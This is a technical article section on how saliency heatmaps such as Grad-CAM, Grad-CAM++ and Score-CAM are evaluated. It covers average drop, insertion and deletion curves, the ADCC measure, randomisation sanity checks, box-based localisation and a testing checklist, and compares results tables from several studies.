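Most published comparisons test the finished map. Let $H$ be the heatmap, enlarged to the size of the photograph $x$ and scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network gives the class a probability of $Y$ for the original photograph, $O$ for the masked photograph $H \odot x$, and $D$ for the opposite mask, $(1-H) \odot x$. Three measures follow, each averaged over many images:

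$$\text{average drop} = 100\,\frac{\max(0,\,Y-O)}{Y}, \qquad \text{average drop in deletion} = 100\,\frac{Y-D}{Y},$$

$$\text{increase in confidence} = 100 \text{ if } O > Y, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

A good map should have a low average drop and high values on the other two measures. If the probability goes from 0.8 to 0.6 for one photograph and from 0.5 to 0.6 for another, the drops are 25% and 0%, so the average drop is 12.5%. The increase in confidence is 50% because the probability rose for one of the two photographs. A rise from 0.5 to 0.501 would have counted the same as the rise to 0.6.

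Insertion and deletion use only the order in which the heatmap ranks the pixels. Deletion replaces pixels with a baseline, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, and insertion starts from the baseline and restores the pixels in the same order. Both are scored by the area under the curve of the class probability against the share of pixels changed, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion. Englebert and colleagues changed 224 pixels at a time in 224 steps. They note that researchers generally prefer a blurred copy of the photograph to a plain colour as the baseline, because a plain colour introduces sharp artificial edges.

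The two-channel example can show all the measures except increase in confidence if we treat the four cells as pixels and the class score as the probability. With the fully connected head, the cells contribute 8, 0, 1 and 1 points to the score. Masking multiplies each cell's contribution by its heatmap value. The areas below are fractions of the full score, averaged over the possible orders when cells are tied.

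| Map | Scaled values | Average drop, % | Drop in deletion, % | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 1, 0, 0.125, 0.125 | 17.5 | 82.5 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| HiResCAM, square root of each value | 1, 0, 0.354, 0.354 | 12.9 | 87.1 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Grad-CAM | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 0.775 | 0.225 |
| Ones everywhere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Taking square roots of the HiResCAM values brightens the dim cells and improves both drop measures, even though the original values were the exact contributions. A map of ones gets perfect results on both measures because its mask leaves the photograph unchanged and the opposite mask removes everything. Adding the drop in deletion to the average drop therefore doesn't prevent broad maps from scoring well. The insertion and deletion areas for the map of ones are no better than chance, which shows that it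 contains no information.

### How broad maps get good scores

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) tested "Fake-CAM", a map of ones with a single zero in the top left corner, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The zero keeps min-max normalisation from failing.

They propose a combined measure, ADCC, that penalises such maps. Its complexity term measures how bright the map is overall. For its coherency term, one runs the heatmap method again on the masked photograph and correlates the new map with the original. With all three terms as fractions between 0 and 1, ADCC is their harmonic mean:

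$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\Big(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\Big)^{-1}$$

The table gives all the results as percentages.

| Network and map | Average drop | Complexity | Deletion | Insertion | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 100.00 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 0.01 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 15.65 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 53.52 |
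| VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 26.33 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 75.65 |
| VGG-16, Score-CAM | 26.13 | 20.27 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 81.66 |
| ResNet-50, Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 100.00 | 38.06 | 38.72 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 22.24 | 17.49 | 48.48 | 75.27 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ | 12.82 | 43.99 | 14.10 | 53.51 | 75.86 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 8.61 | 42.05 | 13.33 | 54.16 | 78.14 |

Fake-CAM had by far the lowest average drop on all six networks in the study. In Poppi and colleagues' results, it also had the highest increase in confidence on four of the six, although they write that it did on all of them. One exception is ResNet-101, where Score-CAM reached 47.93% and Fake-CAM 43.98%.

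The ResNet-50 results give the clearest reason to distrust average drop. That model's head is linear after global average pooling, so Grad-CAM divides the logit correctly among the cells. Yet its average drop was two and a half times that of Grad-CAM++, which ignores negative gradients and produced maps twice as bright. Grad-CAM++ also scored better on insertion and deletion, but by smaller margins. Those smaller differences may come partly from Grad-CAM's final ReLU, which can leave many pixels tied at zero and therefore ranked arbitrarily.

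Insertion alone is not a reliable measure either. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored well above Grad-CAM on insertion, even though it gives nearly every pixel the same value. Grad-CAM did better on deletion, which is a good reason to report both measures.

ADCC eliminates Fake-CAM, but other uninformative maps could still score well. Suppose every photograph gets the same map, a bright spot in the centre with a complexity of 25%, and the average drop is 35% because most objects are near the centre. The map never changes, so its coherency is 100% and its ADCC is about 77.5%, higher than every method in the table on VGG-16 except Score-CAM. The complexity term also lowers the scores of large maps, even when a large map is correct because the classifier relies on the whole background.

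### Comparing the methods

In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh compare six methods on a VGG-16 using 1,000 ImageNet images. The last column gives the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the box around the object.

| Method | Increase in confidence, % | Average drop, % | Drop in deletion, % | Insertion area | Deletion area | Inside box, % |
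|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 24.0 | 31.89 | 30.60 | 0.4427 | 0.0891 | 47.76 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.1 | 30.53 | 27.98 | 0.4350 | 0.0969 | 49.14 |
| XGrad-CAM | 25.0 | 31.36 | 30.48 | 0.4457 | 0.0883 | 47.91 |
| Score-CAM | 22.8 | 29.91 | 27.52 | 0.4345 | 0.1002 | 51.14 |
| Ablation-CAM | 24.1 | 29.41 | 32.52 | 0.4685 | 0.0873 | 51.87 |
| LIFT-CAM | 25.2 | 29.15 | 32.95 | 0.4712 | 0.0866 | 52.43 |

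LIFT-CAM is best in every column, though often by little. The six average drops lie within three percentage points of one another.

The gaps between methods also depend on the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, the average drop was 17.20% for Grad-CAM++ and 30.73% for Grad-CAM, a much larger difference than on ImageNet. Grad-CAM still did better on the drop in deletion there, with 17.43% against 15.85% for Grad-CAM++.

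Numbers from different papers are not comparable. Grad-CAM's average drop on VGG-16 is 31.89% here but 66.42% in the study by Poppi and colleagues, and XGrad-CAM does slightly better than Grad-CAM in one study and clearly worse in the other. Both studies used ImageNet validation images, and a sample of 1,000 is too large for chance to explain a twofold difference, so the implementations or settings probably differed.

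In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and tested its heatmaps on 200 images. They found the reverse of the usual result for Grad-CAM++.

| Measure | Random order | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | 0.211 | 0.110 | 0.081 |
| Insertion area | 0.605 | 0.774 | 0.888 |
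| Average drop, % | not given | 97.40 | 53.71 |
| Increase in confidence, % | not given | 0.50 | 7.50 |

The Grad-CAM++ maps looked sharper and stayed close to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little more. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses the whole hand and that the narrow maps leave out evidence it needs. Masking with a narrow map darkens almost the entire photograph, so some of the 97.40% drop comes from the darkening alone. But Grad-CAM also did better on insertion and deletion, which brightness does not affect, so their conclusion has some independent support.

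Narrow Grad-CAM++ maps are unusual, though. Poppi and colleagues found them broader than Grad-CAM's on all six of their networks. A possible cause is the sign-language network's activation function, Swish, which can produce small negative numbers where a ReLU would give zero. If a channel's total activation is negative, the denominator in the Grad-CAM++ formula can come close to zero even for a positive gradient, and that channel can then dominate the map. Ahmed and Syfullah trained a ReLU version of the network, which was only about one percentage point less accurate. Repeating the comparison on that version would help show whether the narrow maps come from the method or the network.

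*AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, reports a similar pattern on 200 test images, with an average drop of 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++. It gives a similar explanation, that the network draws on the whole leaf. In Lerma and Lucas's test on ordinary photographs, however, masking with Grad-CAM++ left the class probability 1.24 times as high as masking with Grad-CAM, so neither method is more faithful for every network.

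*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) removes pixels and measures the network's accuracy across the whole ImageNet-100 dataset. Grad-CAM did better than random removal, and its maps from the penultimate layer did better than those from an intermediate one. RISE and occlusion, which probe the network with masked images, did better than Grad-CAM when up to 20% of the pixels were removed, but Grad-CAM caught up at 40% to 60%. The paper describes removing the most important pixels first, yet it treats high remaining accuracy as a success, which makes sense only if the least important pixels go first. A report of such a test has to state the removal order, because it determines whether a given curve means success or failure.

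Covering one patch at a time keeps the photograph closer to the original. In the original Grad-CAM experiments, the researchers did this with 2,510 PASCAL VOC images and compared the change in the class score with the heatmap's brightness. Grad-CAM had the highest rank correlation, but it was still weak at 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

A blurred baseline makes the altered photographs look less unnatural, but Englebert and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't prove that the bright pixels are exactly the ones that identify the class. The network may also recognise a masked photograph through different channels from those it used for the original. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, a method called unconstrained EQO kept 79% of its score after the channels that had supported the original prediction were removed, so its good score came largely from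 other channels.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

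Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues say they pass. Guided backpropagation fails, as does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation to get finer detail. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was randomized, and they looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

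Grad-CAM passed, but on Inception v3 its maps were among those that changed least by one measure of visual similarity, SSIM. The two methods that failed scored close to it. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high even when the bright region moves.

When only the head is randomised, the feature maps stay the same and only the channel weights change, so this step tests the weights most directly. EigenCAM doesn't use a class score, so it would give the same map with a random head. Ahmed and Syfullah randomised the head together with the last stage of the network, which produces the feature maps. Their heatmaps became nearly uniform, but the result doesn't establish how much of the change came from the weights.

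A map that passes the test depends on the network, but it can still be wrong. In the two-channel example, Grad-CAM's map changes when the head changes, yet it leaves out the cell that supplies 80% of the score. Grad-CAM also highlighted the strip of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use.

A failed test also needs careful interpretation, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the task and the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, and a sound method will then produce similar maps for both. The study therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the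 label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed the modified test.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on visual assessment of heatmaps. Englebert and colleagues call it the gold standard and say that measures such as insertion should never replace it. Adebayo and colleagues found that integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after they had randomised several blocks of the network, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original. People can notice when a map is odd, but this finding is a strong reason not to rely on visual assessment alone, because a plausible map may come from a network that has learned nothing.

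### Boxes around objects

The original Grad-CAM experiments tested localization with a VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation images. The researchers drew each box around the largest connected region above the 15% threshold. The table gives the errors in per cent.

| Method | Localization, top-1 | Localization, top-5 | Classification, top-1 | Classification, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original network | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 | 10.89 |
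| CAM, rebuilt network | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 | 12.20 |

Grad-CAM's top-1 localization error is lower than the 59.65% in the comparison of pooling rules, so the two experiments probably used different settings.

Subtracting the classification errors shows that Grad-CAM had the right class but a wrong box in 26.13% of images, which is 37.5% of those classified correctly. For CAM, the figures are 23.80% and 35.7%. CAM's boxes were therefore slightly better when the class was right, and Grad-CAM's small advantage in top-1 localization comes from leaving the classifier unchanged. CAM also had the lower top-5 localization error, despite its worse classifier.

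Even a box that matched the labelled one perfectly would not show that a map is faithful to the model. Englebert and colleagues describe a model for detecting fractures in X-rays that seemed to rely on the plaster cast. A faithful map for that model should highlight the cast, so it would fail a test based on boxes around fractures, while a misleading map that highlighted the bone would pass. Kim and colleagues showed that the boxes also depend on the choice of normalisation, which doesn't change what the network computed.

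Where a heatmap highlights the image is a fair test of its faithfulness if the experimenter knows which part of the image determines the label, as with the digits and shapes. Jung and Oh reason that a dependable map should overlap with the target object, but this holds only if the network uses the object, and people usually make the heatmap to find out whether it does.

### A checklist for testing a heatmap

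1. Fix the class score, layer and normalisation rule before comparing methods, and run every method on the same images.
2. Multiply per-unit channel weights by total activation, remove the channels in that order, and compare the fall in the class score with random orders.
3. Plot both insertion and deletion, with a blurred and a plain baseline. Include a random order and a fixed central spot as controls.
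4. Report average drop only alongside the map's overall brightness, or keep the same number of pixels for every method.
5. Randomise the head alone, then the earlier layers, and measure the change in the map as well as looking at it.
6. Train a network on images where a known mark or object determines the label, and check that the map finds it.
7. Use boxes to judge localization only.
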